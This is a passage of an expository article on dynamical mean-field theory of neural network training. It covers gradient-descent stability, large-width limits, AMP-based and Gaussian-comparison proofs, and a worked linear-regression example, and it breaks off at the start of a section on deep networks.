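# Dynamical mean-field theory of neural network training and its limits

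## Wide networks, training trajectories and the mean-field idea

Dynamical mean-field theory (DMFT) is a method for calculating how a very large random system changes over time. It replaces the system's many interacting parts with one typical part, which is driven by random noise and a memory of its own past. The statistics of that noise and memory must match those calculated from the typical part's own motion. Physicists developed the method around 1980 to study disordered magnets, and researchers now apply it to neural network training. In this setting, the parts are neurons, weights or training examples, and researchers usually want to calculate the network's error after a given amount of training.

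A common complaint is that the theory covers only idealised training, with infinitely small steps, one fixed learning rate and smooth functions. Practitioners take large steps, use optimisers that adjust their own learning rates, and add penalties with sharp corners. Whether the complaint is fair depends on the problem in a given case. The continuous-time equations may not apply, the existing proofs may not cover the case, the equations may take too much computer time to solve, or the assumption of infinite size may fail. Any one of these problems can occur without the others.

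### Training as a trajectory

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. In a two-layer network, the first set of weights combines the inputs into intermediate values, a fixed nonlinear function (the activation) transforms each value, and a second set of weights combines the results into an output. The unit that computes each intermediate value is called a neuron, and the number of neurons in a layer is the layer's width. Training starts from random weights and changes them to reduce the loss, which is the average error over the training examples. The error can be measured, for example, by the squared difference between the output and the right answer. The test loss is the same average over examples not used in training.

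Gradient descent lowers the loss by repeated small moves downhill:

$$w_{k+1} = w_k - \eta\,\nabla L(w_k).$$

Here $w_k$ stands for all the weights after $k$ steps, $\nabla L$ is the gradient of the loss, and $\eta$ is the step size, or learning rate. Full-batch gradient descent computes the gradient from every training example at each step, while stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses a small random subset called the batch. If $\eta$ shrinks towards zero while the number of steps grows as $1/\eta$, the weights approach a smooth curve that solves $dw/dt = -\nabla L(w)$, with time $t = \eta k$. Much of the theory starts from this limit, called gradient flow, because differential equations are easier to handle than long sequences of discrete steps.

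The price of that convenience shows up already with one weight. Take the loss $L(w) = \tfrac{\lambda}{2}(w-w^*)^2$, a parabola with its minimum at $w^*$ and curvature $\lambda$. The gradient is $\lambda(w-w^*)$, so a single step turns the error $e_k = w_k - w^*$ into

$$e_{k+1} = (1-\eta\lambda)\,e_k .$$

Suppose $\lambda = 4$. A step size of 0.1 multiplies the error by 0.6 each time, so the weight moves steadily towards the minimum. With a step size of 0.4 the factor is −0.6, so the weight jumps across the minimum at every step but still gets closer. At 0.6 the factor is −1.4, and after ten steps the error is almost 29 times as large as at the start. The threshold is $\eta = 2/\lambda$, here 0.5, at which the weight alternates between two points forever. Gradient flow has no such threshold, because its solution $e(t) = e(0)\,e^{-\lambda t}$ shrinks for any positive curvature.

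With many weights, a quadratic loss has a separate curvature $\lambda$, and so a separate factor $1-\eta\lambda$, along each of a set of perpendicular directions. As the step size $\eta$ grows, the direction with the largest curvature becomes unstable first. That curvature, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives, is called the sharpness, so the limit on the step size is 2 divided by the sharpness. A real network's loss is not quadratic, and its sharpness changes as the weights move. In full-batch training, the sharpness often rises until it reaches $2/\eta$ and then hovers there. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2026) reviews this state, usually called the edge of stability. Gradient-flow equations cannot describe this behaviour, even if they are exact in other respects.

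### Why size brings predictability

Two training runs of a large network that start from different random weights end with entirely different individual weights, but their loss curves are often nearly the same. This happens because random differences between the weights average out, just as the share of heads in a million coin tosses is very close to a half even though each toss is unpredictable.

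Linear regression gives a less trivial case. Let each of $n$ examples have $d$ independent random inputs of unit variance, and let the loss be half the mean squared error. The curvature matrix depends on the random data, but when $n$ and $d$ grow together at a fixed ratio $\delta = n/d$, its nonzero eigenvalues fill the interval from $(1-\delta^{-1/2})^2$ to $(1+\delta^{-1/2})^2$. *Disordered Dynamics in High Dimensions* (Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2026) recovers this classical result from DMFT. With as many examples as inputs, the upper end is 4, so practically every large data set of this kind has the same stability limit, a step size of 0.5.

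Averaging alone does not settle how the weights move, because they are not independent coins. Each influences the others throughout training. The mean-field argument deals with this, and Baron (2026), in *Random matrix theory*, works it through for a simple system of $N$ components,

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = -r x_i + \sum_j J_{ij}x_j .$$

On its own, each component decays at rate $r$. The couplings $J_{ij}$ are random but fixed in time, with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2/N$. The parameter $\Gamma$ measures how strongly the influence of $j$ on $i$ correlates with that of $i$ on $j$.

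When we add one more component, $x_0$, the others act on it through the sum of $J_{0j}x_j$ over $j$. If we use the trajectories they would have followed without $x_0$, this sum has many small independent terms, so by the central limit theorem it behaves as Gaussian noise. The noise is correlated over short times because the couplings are fixed and the other components change only slightly.

But the new component $x_0$ also affects the others. It slightly changes component $j$ through $J_{j0}$, which shifts that component's later path, and the shift acts back on $x_0$ through $J_{0j}$. Each of these $N$ feedback effects is of order $1/N$, but when $\Gamma$ is not zero they share a nonzero average and add up. By the law of large numbers, their total is no longer random, and it makes $x_0$ depend on its own past.

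The last step is to notice that nothing distinguishes the newcomer from the rest. Its statistics must be the statistics of the components that act on it. Every component therefore follows

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -r x + \Gamma\sigma^2\int_0^t R(t,s)\,x(s)\,ds + \zeta(t),$$

where the noise $\zeta$ has covariance $\sigma^2 C(t,s)$. The functions $C$ and $R$ are averages over the very process that they help to define:

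$$C(t,s) = \frac1N\sum_i x_i(t)\,x_i(s), \qquad R(t,s) = \frac1N\sum_i \frac{\partial x_i(t)}{\partial h_i(s)} .$$

$C$ is the correlation function, the average product of a component's values at two times. At equal times it measures the typical squared size of a component, and at different times it measures how much of the earlier state survives in the later one. The response function $R$ measures how far a small push $h_i$ to component $i$ at time $s$ shifts its position at time $t$. A push cannot affect the past, so $R$ is zero when $t$ is earlier than $s$. When $\Gamma = 0$, the response is $R(t,s) = e^{-r(t-s)}$, so the effect of a push fades at the component's own decay rate $r$.

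In thermal equilibrium, a general law ties the response function to the correlation function, so one of them is enough. Away from equilibrium the law need not hold and each function needs its own equation, as Cugliandolo (2023) stresses in *Recent Applications of Dynamical Mean-Field Methods*. A network that has just started training from random weights is far from equilibrium. Bordelon (2026), in *Dynamical Mean Field Theory, Random Matrices and Learning in High Dimensions*, gives an example where the difference matters, a model whose first layer stays random while training changes only the second. When the number of features equals the number of examples, the test loss grows like the square root of the training time, even though the eigenvalues that determine the response are never negative, which would suggest a steadily falling loss. The loss depends on the correlation function, which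 the eigenvalues alone do not determine.

Because $C$ and $R$ appear on both sides of the equations, the usual way to solve them is to guess $C$ and $R$, simulate many copies of the single typical component, average over the copies to get better values, and repeat. This avoids simulating all $N$ components, but computing each step now requires the typical component's whole history, whereas the original system's next state depended only on its present one. The tables for $C$ and $R$ also grow with the square of the number of time steps.

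### From spin glasses to learning

The argument comes from the physics of spin glasses, materials with magnetic atoms at random positions, so that some pairs tend to align and others to point in opposite directions. When the material cools, the atoms freeze into random orientations (Urbani, 2024, *Statistical physics of complex systems*). In a much-studied simplification, the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model, every pair of spins interacts through its own random coupling, so each spin receives many small influences. Baron credits Sompolinsky and Zippelius with the first dynamical mean-field theory of such systems, in papers of 1981 and 1982 that built on earlier work by de Dominicis.

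In 1988 Sompolinsky, Crisanti and Sommers applied the idea to recurrent neural networks with random connections, in which neurons feed back on one another. Their connections from $i$ to $j$ and from $j$ to $i$ were independent (the case $\Gamma=0$), so the memory term dropped out and Gaussian noise was enough. When connections in the two directions are correlated, the simple central-limit argument fails because a neuron's inputs depend on its own earlier activity. *Introduction to dynamical mean-field theory of randomly connected neural networks* (Zou and Huang, 2023) derives the resulting memory term.

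Crisanti, Horner and Sommers, and separately Cugliandolo and Kurchan, published the other landmark results in 1993. They treated the spherical $p$-spin model, in which random couplings join groups of $p$ spins and a constraint fixes the total squared length of the spins. For this model the theory closes completely: one can write a pair of equations for $C$ and $R$ with no need to simulate a typical spin. At zero temperature the model's motion is gradient descent on a random, rugged landscape, which already comes close to a description of training. (The dynamical mean-field theory that physicists use for electrons in solids is a different tool with the same name.)

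### How reused data create memory

In training, the data play the part of the random couplings. A small calculation shows when they leave a memory behind. Take a linear model with $d$ weights and output $w\cdot x/\sqrt d$, where $x$ is an input vector with random entries of unit variance. Let $\Delta$ be the right answer minus the output on this example. One gradient step on the loss $\tfrac12\Delta^2$ adds $\eta\Delta\,x/\sqrt d$ to the weights, which changes the error on the same example to

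$$\Delta_{\text{new}} = \Big(1-\eta\,\frac{|x|^2}{d}\Big)\Delta \approx (1-\eta)\,\Delta .$$

This is the factor $1-\eta\lambda$ again, with $\lambda = 1$. For $\eta = 0.5$ and a starting error of 1, the error is 0.5 at the second visit to the example and 0.25 at the third, so each error depends directly on the previous one.

If the second step uses a fresh example $x'$, the first step has changed the error on it by $\eta\Delta\,(x\cdot x')/d$. Two unrelated random vectors are nearly perpendicular, so for $d = 10{,}000$ the overlap $(x\cdot x')/d$ is typically about 0.01 in size, and the change about 0.005. This change vanishes as $d$ grows, so the error on a fresh example barely depends on which particular example came before it.

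Full-batch training revisits every example at every step. For gradient flow on linear regression, Bordelon and Pehlevan find that the error on a typical training example obeys

$$\Delta(t) = u(t) + \varepsilon - \frac1\delta\int_0^t R(t,s)\,\Delta(s)\,ds .$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is random noise in the example's label and $R$ is the response function of the weights. The Gaussian term $u(t)$, together with $\varepsilon$, is the error the model would have made on this example if it had not been trained on it. The integral subtracts what the weights have learned from the model's earlier errors on the example. This memory term therefore accounts for the gap between training loss and test loss, and the factor $1/\delta$ makes the gap close as data become plentiful. A companion equation for a typical weight completes the system. Both losses can then be computed from equal-time correlation functions,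 and simulations with 1,000 weights closely match the calculated curves.

With half as many examples as weights ($\delta = 1/2$), the response function levels off at 0.5. On average, half of any push to the weights remains forever, because it lies in directions that no example constrains and gradient descent never corrects. With four times as many examples as weights, the response function decays to zero, eventually at a rate of 1/4 per unit of time.

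### Two limits and two regimes

"Large" has two meanings in this literature, and results for one need not hold for the other. The regression example uses the proportional limit, in which the number of examples $n$ and the input dimension $d$ grow together at a fixed ratio $\delta$. In this limit, the randomness that averages out is mainly in the data, and the typical component is a weight or a training example. The limit is useful for studying how much data a task needs.

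In the infinite-width limit, the hidden layers grow without bound while the number of training examples and steps stays fixed. The theory describes a typical neuron, and the randomness comes only from the starting weights, so the predictions depend on the particular training examples. Memory also arises in this limit, but here it comes from reusing the starting weights. At every step, the random starting values of a weight matrix carry signals forward through the network, and their transpose carries the error signals back. Some models combine the limits, such as Bordelon and Pehlevan's deep networks without nonlinear activations, in which width, input dimension and number of examples all grow in proportion.

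Both limits take the size to infinity first, at a fixed training time. Bordelon warns that taking time to infinity before size can give a different answer. In the $p$-spin model with $p$ of at least 3, for a certain range of temperatures, an infinite system does not reach equilibrium in any fixed time, although a finite one would if run long enough. A DMFT that is accurate for the first thousand steps may therefore be inaccurate for a network of fixed size that trains for an extremely long time.

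Taking the infinite-width limit also involves choosing how to scale the network's output. A two-layer network sums the contributions of $N$ neurons and multiplies the sum by a factor that keeps the output from growing with $N$. If the factor is $1/\sqrt N$, each neuron's contribution needs to shift by only about $1/\sqrt N$ to move the output by a fixed amount, since $N$ coordinated shifts of that size, times $1/\sqrt N$, make 1. The neurons in a very wide network therefore hardly move. In this lazy regime, hidden representations stay almost as they were at the start, and the network trains like a linear model built on fixed random features. Huang and Deng describe the regime through the tangent kernel, a table of how strongly a training step on one input changes the output on another, which stays constant in this regime.

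With a factor of $1/N$ and a learning rate rescaled to match, the same change in output requires every neuron to shift by an amount that does not shrink with width. Hidden representations then change during training, and this is the feature-learning regime. Bordelon connects the two with a single parameter $\gamma$ that divides the output: values near zero give lazy training, and large values give strong changes in the features. The difference has consequences for the difficulty of the theory. In the lazy case, correlations at the starting time are enough. In the feature-learning case the equations need correlation and response functions for all pairs of times. (Plain linear regression has no hidden layer, so for it the question does not arise.)

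### The network as a distribution of neurons

Another theory of wide networks is also called "mean-field", and readers easily confuse it with DMFT. Mei, Montanari and Nguyen (2018) developed it in *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks* for two-layer networks whose output is the average over $N$ neurons, and several other groups reached similar equations at about the same time. The theory starts from the fact that the order of the neurons doesn't matter, so the test loss depends only on the density $\rho(\theta)$ of their parameters, where $\theta$ collects the $D$ parameters of one neuron.

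Training then moves this density around like a gas. For squared loss and a constant learning-rate schedule, it follows

$$\partial_t\rho = 2\,\nabla\!\cdot\!\big(\rho\,\nabla\Psi\big), \qquad \Psi(\theta) = V(\theta) + \int U(\theta,\theta')\,\rho(\theta')\,d\theta' .$$

The potential $V$ is low where a neuron's output agrees with the labels. The interaction $U$ is high where two neurons produce similar outputs, so it tends to push duplicates apart. Neurons cannot jump between distant parameter values, so the density $\rho$ can change only by flowing, and training can still get stuck even though the loss is convex in $\rho$.

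Mei and colleagues proved that SGD stays close to this equation when the step size is well below $1/D$ and the number of neurons is well above $D$. In one test they trained 800 neurons, with a step size of $10^{-6}$, to tell apart two clouds of points in 40 dimensions that had the same centre but different spreads. Histograms of the lengths of the neurons' weight vectors matched the calculated density throughout training.

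The proof also assumes that training never revisits an example. As argued above, such training leaves no memory of individual examples. Each neuron moves in a smooth field that the whole population creates, and the density at one moment determines the density at all later ones. DMFT for reused data, by contrast, needs the noise and memory terms and describes whole trajectories rather than a sequence of snapshots. It also avoids solving for a density in $D$ dimensions, which is hard for large $D$ unless the problem has enough symmetry to reduce it, as the two clouds did.

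They also treat the step size differently. The distribution-of-neurons equation arises only as the step size goes to zero, as *Mean-Field Analysis for Learning Subspace-Sparse Polynomials with Gaussian Input* (2024) states in its definition of the limit. DMFT can be written in continuous time, for gradient flow and similar smooth processes, or in discrete time, for a fixed number of updates whose size does not vanish. The discrete version replaces the integrals with sums over earlier steps, and Bordelon writes the infinite-width equations in this form. The argument about adding one more component does not require small steps, because the central limit theorem and the law of large numbers apply at each update as long as the number of updates stays fixed while the network grows.

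## Gradient descent on random data

Physicists used DMFT to study learning in the proportional limit for several years before anyone proved that the equations were correct. *The high-dimensional asymptotics of first order methods with random data* (Celentano, Cheng and Montanari, 2026; first released in 2021) gives a proof for gradient flow that covers linear regression, logistic regression (a standard model for yes-or-no labels) and two-layer networks with a fixed number of neurons. Earlier proofs, for spin glasses, had relied on thermal noise, which gradient flow lacks. The new proof therefore needed a different argument, which also covers gradient descent with large steps.

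Training is simpler to analyze when the ratio $\delta = n/d$ is very large or very small. If $\delta$ is huge, the training loss is close to its average over all possible data, and training follows that average. If $\delta$ is tiny, the model has so much freedom that gradient flow quickly fits every example, at least for most reasonable losses. For cases in between, statisticians often study the shape of the loss surface and try to show, for instance, that it has no bad local minima. Celentano and colleagues see two weaknesses in this approach. It is accurate only when examples greatly outnumber inputs, and because it is a worst-case analysis, it cannot account for cases where bad minima exist but training avoids them. DMFT instead tracks the path that training takes across the loss surface.

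### A typical weight and a typical prediction

Start with a single neuron whose weights $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_d$ multiply the $d$ inputs. Its prediction on example $i$ is $r_i = x_i\cdot\theta$, and the entries of $x_i$ are independent with mean zero and variance $1/d$. Let $\ell(r,z)$ be the derivative of the loss on one example with respect to the prediction $r$, where $z$ is random noise in the label. If the label is nothing but noise and the loss is half the squared error, then $\ell = r - z$, which is simply the prediction error. Gradient flow moves weight $j$ at the speed

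$$\frac{d\theta_j}{dt} = -\frac1\delta\sum_{i=1}^n x_{ij}\,\ell(r_i,z_i).$$

(The loss here is $d$ times the average over examples, so each weight moves by a noticeable amount in a time that does not depend on $d$.)

As $n$ and $d$ grow, a typical weight $\theta(t)$ and a typical prediction $r(t)$ on a training example obey

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\Gamma(t)\,\theta(t) - \int_0^t R_\ell(t,s)\,\theta(s)\,ds + v(t),$$

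$$r(t) = u(t) - \frac1\delta\int_0^t R_\theta(t,s)\,\ell\big(r(s),z\big)\,ds,$$

where $v$ and $u$ are independent Gaussian noises with mean zero.

The drift $-\Gamma\theta$ and the memory integral in the weight equation both come from feedback through the training examples. A small change in one weight shifts the predictions on all $n$ examples, which in turn changes the gradient for that weight. The immediate part of this feedback is the drift, and $\Gamma$ is the average curvature of the loss as a function of the prediction, which is 1 for half the squared error. The delayed part is the memory integral. For squared loss, $R_\ell$ is negative, so the memory integral weakens the effect of the drift. Earlier training has reduced the errors on these examples, so they now change the weight less than new examples would.

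The noise $v$ arises because the gradient is a sum of many small contributions from a finite number of examples, so it fluctuates around its average. The prediction equation extends the earlier one for training errors in linear regression to other losses. As before, $u$ is the prediction without training on this example, and the integral is the effect of that training.

Five conditions close the system. Writing $\ell(t)$ for $\ell(r(t),z)$ and angle brackets for averages over the noise, they are

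$$\langle v(t)v(s)\rangle = \tfrac1\delta\langle \ell(t)\ell(s)\rangle, \qquad \langle u(t)u(s)\rangle = \langle\theta(t)\theta(s)\rangle,$$

$$\Gamma(t) = \Big\langle\frac{\partial \ell(t)}{\partial r(t)}\Big\rangle, \qquad R_\ell(t,s) = \Big\langle\frac{\partial \ell(t)}{\partial u(s)}\Big\rangle, \qquad R_\theta(t,s) = \Big\langle\frac{\partial\theta(t)}{\partial v(s)}\Big\rangle .$$

The weights and the predictions thus each determine the noise in the other. Likewise, the weights determine the response function $R_\theta$ in the equation for the predictions, and the predictions determine $R_\ell$ in the equation for the weights. With several neurons, $\theta$ and $r$ become short vectors with one entry per neuron, and the correlation and response functions become small matrices.

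The weight equation is linear even when the loss is complicated, so a typical weight at any time is a multiple of its starting value plus Gaussian noise. Only the prediction equation is nonlinear. Celentano and colleagues estimate heuristically that, as $\delta$ grows, the noise $v$ shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt\delta$ and the memory terms as $1/\delta$, leaving only the drift.

In most problems the label depends on the input through some true weights $\theta^*$, which seems to break the assumption that $z$ is independent of the data. Celentano and colleagues handle this by adding $\theta^*$ to the system as extra weights that stay fixed. The weight equation then gains a term proportional to $\theta^*$, which for squared loss pulls each weight towards its true value.

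By the theorem, the distribution of all $d$ weight trajectories, up to any fixed time, converges to the distribution of the typical trajectory. The same holds for the $n$ predictions. The average of any bounded continuous function of a weight's path, taken over the weights of a large model, is therefore close to the value that the equations give. The squared error is unbounded, and Celentano and colleagues need Gaussian inputs to cover it. *Dynamical mean-field analysis of adaptive Langevin diffusions* (Fan, Ko and colleagues, 2025) proves a stronger kind of convergence that includes squared quantities without requiring Gaussian inputs, but only for linear models and with random noise added to the motion.

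Celentano and colleagues define $R_\theta$ and $R_\ell$ through equations obtained by formally differentiating the two above, and they never need to show that the solutions are real responses. Fan and colleagues show this for the linear models they study. If one nudges single weights in the full high-dimensional system and averages the effects, the result converges to $R_\theta$. The corresponding average over training examples converges to $R_\ell$.

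### From gradient steps to message passing

To prove the theorem, Celentano and colleagues first replace gradient flow with gradient descent with a small step size $\eta$. The resulting error vanishes as $\eta$ shrinks, uniformly in $n$ and $d$, so they can study the discrete steps as $n$ and $d$ go to infinity and shrink $\eta$ afterwards.

The central idea is to rewrite the discrete steps as approximate message passing (AMP), a family of iterative algorithms whose step-by-step statistics are known exactly in high dimensions. Like gradient descent, these algorithms multiply alternately by the data matrix $X$, whose rows are the examples, and by its transpose. They differ in that each step also includes correction terms built from the earlier steps. Let $\theta_k$ be the weight vector after $k$ gradient steps and $\ell_k$ the vector of loss derivatives on all the examples. The AMP variables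 are

$$a_{k+1} = -\frac1\delta X^{\top}\ell_k + \sum_{j\le k}\xi_{kj}\,\theta_j, \qquad b_k = X\theta_k + \frac1\delta\sum_{j<k}\zeta_{kj}\,\ell_j .$$

The numbers $\xi_{kj}$ and $\zeta_{kj}$ are average derivatives, chosen so that the corrections exactly cancel the feedback from reusing the same $X$. The entries of $a_{k+1}$ and $b_k$ then behave like Gaussian variables, and their covariances follow from those of earlier steps by a recursion called state evolution.

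Solving for the gradient step gives

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k + \eta\Big(a_{k+1} - \sum_{j\le k}\xi_{kj}\,\theta_j\Big), \qquad X\theta_k = b_k - \frac1\delta\sum_{j<k}\zeta_{kj}\,\ell_j .$$

These are the DMFT equations with sums in place of integrals. The Gaussian variables $a$ and $b$ correspond to the noises $v$ and $u$. The coefficient $\xi_{kk}$ is the drift $\Gamma$, and the other coefficients are the response functions, up to a factor of $\eta$. So the memory in DMFT consists of AMP's correction terms, moved to the other side of the equation.

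The remaining step, letting $\eta$ go to zero, is the technically hard one. The reduction of discrete algorithms to AMP was already known, but it was not clear that the discrete equations approach the continuous ones, or even that the continuous ones have a unique solution. Celentano and colleagues start from a guess for $\Gamma$, $R_\ell$ and the correlations of $\ell$. They use it to solve the weight equation, then put the resulting correlation and response functions into the prediction equation to get a new guess. Each round at least halves the distance between two guesses, provided the distance is defined to discount later times strongly enough. So there is only one solution, and repeated rounds converge to it. By the same estimate, the discrete solution approaches the continuous one as the step size shrinks.

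The reduction extends beyond gradient flow to any first-order method, meaning one that repeatedly multiplies by $X$ and its transpose. Every such method is equivalent to some AMP algorithm followed by simple processing of each coordinate. Under suitable assumptions, the most accurate of these methods for estimating a signal is Bayes AMP, which uses the known distributions of signal and noise. This explains why physicists had found that Bayes AMP did better than noisy gradient methods when they solved both sets of equations numerically.

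The AMP argument does not require the step size $\eta$ to be small. Celentano and colleagues remark that anyone interested in gradient descent with a non-vanishing step size can stop midway through the proof and use the discrete equations, which are exact in the limit of large $n$ and $d$ for any fixed number of steps. The continuous equations apply only when the step size tends to zero as the system grows, though it can do so arbitrarily slowly.

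### Linear regression with large steps

Noiseless linear regression with twice as many examples as weights ($\delta = 2$) can be worked out by hand. Let $e$ be the difference between a weight and its true value, scaled so that the average of $e^2$ is 1 at the start. For these inputs, the average of $e^2$ is also the test loss as a fraction of its starting value. The errors $e$ obey the same discrete equations, with $r$ now the prediction error and $\ell = r$.

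The initial prediction errors have variance 1, so the noise $v_0$ has variance $1/\delta = 0.5$. With $\eta = 0.5$, the first step gives $e_1 = 0.5\,e_0 + 0.5\,v_0$, whose average square is $0.25 + 0.125 = 0.375$.

Memory enters at the second step. The error on a training example is now $r_1 = u_1 - 0.25\,r_0$. Its average square is 0.1875, only half the 0.375 that the model would have on a new example. The weight equation becomes

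$$e_2 = 0.5\,e_1 + 0.125\,e_0 + 0.5\,v_1 ,$$

in which the middle term is the memory. The new noise $v_1$ also correlates with $v_0$, because the same inputs produce both. Working out the average square gives about 0.227.

If the second step used a new set of $2d$ examples instead, the memory term and the correlation would both disappear. Each step would multiply the squared error by 0.375, leaving about 0.141 after two. The gap between 0.141 and 0.227 is entirely the effect of reusing the data. (The comparison is per step, and the fresh-data run consumes twice as many examples. For a fixed supply of examples, reuse can be a clear gain: later papers that built on the theorem found that two-layer networks can learn from substantially less data if they revisit it.)

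Random matrix theory provides an independent check. With the factor $1-\eta\lambda$ per step along each direction of curvature $\lambda$, the relative squared error after $k$ steps is the average of $(1-\eta\lambda)^{2k}$ over the eigenvalues of the data covariance matrix. For $\delta = 2$ the averages of $\lambda$, $\lambda^2$, $\lambda^3$ and $\lambda^4$ are 1, 1.5, 2.75 and 5.625. Expanding the powers gives

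$$E_1 = 1 - 2\eta + 1.5\,\eta^2, \qquad E_2 = 1 - 4\eta + 9\eta^2 - 11\eta^3 + 5.625\,\eta^4 ,$$

and putting in $\eta = 0.5$ returns 0.375 and 0.227.

The agreement extends beyond this example because, as Bordelon and Pehlevan explain, the response function of a linear system is the average of $e^{-\lambda t}$ over the eigenvalues, so it contains the whole spectrum. *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (2024) recovers the edges of the spectrum by solving a quadratic equation for the transformed response function and finding where the solution becomes complex. For more general linear models, *Two-Point Deterministic Equivalence for Stochastic Gradient Dynamics in Linear Models* (2025) derives the training curves from random matrix theory and finds that they match the DMFT results.

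At $\delta = 2$ the largest eigenvalue is about 2.914, so the stability threshold is 2/2.914, or about 0.686. A step size of 1 is well above this threshold, but the squared error still falls to 0.5 after the first step, because most directions have curvatures below 2 and the error along them shrinks. The squared error along the other directions grows at every step, by a factor of almost 3.7 along the steepest. The total rises to 0.625 after two steps and to about 1.22 after three, which is higher than at the start.

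| Training | First step | Second step |
|---|---|---|
| $\eta = 0.5$, same data | 0.375 | 0.227 |
| $\eta = 0.5$, fresh data | 0.375 | 0.141 |
| Gradient flow, times 0.5 and 1 | 0.453 | 0.268 |
| $\eta = 1$, same data | 0.500 | 0.625 |
| $\eta = 1$, fresh data | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| Gradient flow, times 1 and 2 | 0.268 | 0.130 |

Using fresh data at each step also changes the result at $\eta = 1$, where the error then halves at every step. The average squared error keeps falling for any step size below 4/3, almost twice the threshold for reused data. Fresh data allow larger steps because each new sample has different steep directions. With reused data, these directions stay the same, so the error along them compounds when the step size is above the threshold.

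Under gradient flow the squared error is the average of $e^{-2\lambda t}$, which can only decrease. The continuous-time equations are therefore somewhat off at $\eta = 0.5$ and qualitatively wrong at $\eta = 1$, where the error diverges. The discrete-time equations give the right numbers in both cases. The objection that DMFT cannot handle large steps therefore applies, at least for this model, only to its continuous-time version.

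The continuous version is still better for some questions, such as how fast training eventually converges. At $\delta = 2$ the smallest curvature is about 0.086, which sets the eventual rate of gradient flow. For a general convex loss the curvature changes during training, and classical theory gives only a crude bound based on the smallest curvature anywhere. Celentano and colleagues sketch how to get the exact rate from the DMFT equations. Close to the minimum, the response functions depend only on the time difference, and a generalised random-matrix equation then gives the rate. They prove that convergence is exponential if the loss on each example is strongly convex (curved upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere) and $\delta > 1$, or if the loss is convex and training includes a penalty on the squared size of the weights. They leave open when else convergence is exponential.

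### What the assumptions are for

The theorem requires the entries of $X$ to be independent, with mean zero, equal variance and sub-Gaussian tails, which means that extreme values are at least as rare as for a Gaussian variable. Independence and equal variance make the averages over weights and examples match the theory's predictions. The tail condition helps keep the factor by which $X$ can stretch a vector bounded as $n$ and $d$ grow. Without such a bound, the error from replacing gradient flow with small steps could grow with the size of the system.

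If these conditions hold, the shape of the distribution does not affect the limiting equations. For example, inputs that are $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability (before division by $\sqrt d$) lead to the same equations as Gaussian inputs. This property, called universality, follows from the proof's use of AMP, because Chen and Lam had already proved it for AMP in 2021. The independence condition still excludes data such as photographs, in which neighbouring pixels resemble each other.

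A second group of conditions concerns the loss. The derivative $\ell$ must be Lipschitz, meaning that it changes by at most a fixed multiple of any change in the prediction. This prevents the weights from diverging in finite time, and the AMP theorems also require it. The slope of $\ell$ (its Jacobian for several neurons) must be Lipschitz as well. This slope appears directly in $\Gamma$ and in the response functions, so if it could jump, two nearly identical guesses for the solution might lead to very different responses, and the halving argument would fail.

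Both conditions hold for half the squared error of a linear model and for the logistic loss. They also hold for a neuron with a smooth, bounded activation, such as the hyperbolic tangent, if the labels are bounded. If the model squares its output before comparing it with the label, $\ell$ grows like the cube of that output and the theorem does not apply as stated. Losses and activations with corners also fail, though later proofs relax the smoothness condition. The theorem covers some procedures that are not descent, because $\ell$ need not be the gradient of any loss and may change during training.

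The last restriction is the fixed time horizon. The bounds on the correlation and response functions can grow exponentially with time, and the proof does not cover the case where time and size go to infinity together. With this scaling of the loss, gradient descent still comes close to an optimum within a fixed horizon on many problems. On others it shows no progress until a time that grows with the logarithm of $d$, and these problems need further arguments.

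The proof also assumes that every step uses all the data. Celentano and colleagues expect similar memory effects in minibatch SGD that revisits examples, but their theorem does not cover that case.

### A proof by Gaussian comparison

Panahi (2026) derives the DMFT equations without AMP in *A Gaussian Comparison Theorem for Training Dynamics in Machine Learning*. Time is discrete from the start, and the updates can follow a wide range of full-batch rules, including gradient descent with momentum, in which each step carries over part of the previous one. The data come from a Gaussian mixture, where each example belongs to one of a few clusters, each with its own mean and its own correlations between inputs. The inputs can therefore be correlated, which Celentano and colleagues do not allow, but they must be Gaussian within each cluster. Panahi suggests, but does not prove, that the result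 may hold more widely.

The method treats a whole training run as the solution of one large system of equations whose unknowns are the weights and predictions at all steps. Because the data are Gaussian, the left-hand side of this system is a Gaussian random function of the unknowns. Panahi constructs a second random function with matching covariances, replacing the data matrix with independent Gaussian vectors. An extension of Gordon's comparison lemma, a classical tool for relating two Gaussian processes, implies that the solutions of the two systems have the same distribution.

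This equality holds exactly at any size, but for a slightly perturbed version of training that has extra random terms in each step. For a fixed number of steps, the perturbation can be made to vanish as the numbers of examples and inputs grow, leaving the DMFT description. The update rules must again be Lipschitz. Panahi also assumes that a DMFT solution exists and that the relevant averages converge to fixed values, whereas Celentano and colleagues prove that a solution exists for their models.

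The comparison may also offer a way to analyze finite systems. The unwanted terms would cancel if one parameter of the perturbation, $z$, satisfied $z^2 = -1$. No real number does, so Panahi conjectures that one can compute the results for real $z$ and extrapolate. To test this, Panahi trained a single neuron on 2,000 examples with 2,000 inputs, 100,000 times, and measured how much individual runs scatter around the DMFT curve. The extrapolated formula came close to the measured scatter for a smoothed version of the ReLU activation (which outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise). It was inaccurate for the exact ReLU, perhaps because of the corner at zero.

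In this example the corrections to DMFT may well be negligible. Panahi expects them to dominate if the number of steps or neurons grows in proportion to the number of examples. In that case DMFT itself may fail, whatever the step size.

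## Deep networks of very large width

The theorem for random data covers networks with a single hidden layer and a small, fixed number of neurons. Many networks in use have dozens of layers with thousands of neurons each. *Self-Consistent Dynamical Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in Wide Neural Networks* (Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2022) derives a DMFT for such deep networks in the infinite-width limit. This theory doesn't require random inputs, so it can predict, for example, how a wide network learns ten particular photographs.

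The equations describe how similar the network's internal responses to different examples are, and how these similarities change during training. They do not follow individual weights, of which there are more than six million between two successive layers of 2,500 neurons.

### Two kernels for each layer

Suppose the network has $L$ hidden layers of $N$ neurons and trains on $n$ examples. For example $\mu$, let $h^\ell_\mu$ be the vector of inputs that the neurons in layer $\ell$ receive, before the activation function $\phi$ acts on them. Then

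$$h^1_\mu = \frac{1}{\sqrt d}W^0x_\mu,\qquad h^{\ell+1}_\mu = \frac{1}{\sqrt N}W^\ell\phi(h^\ell_\mu),\qquad f_\mu = \frac{1}{\gamma_0N}\,w\cdot\phi(h^L_\mu),$$

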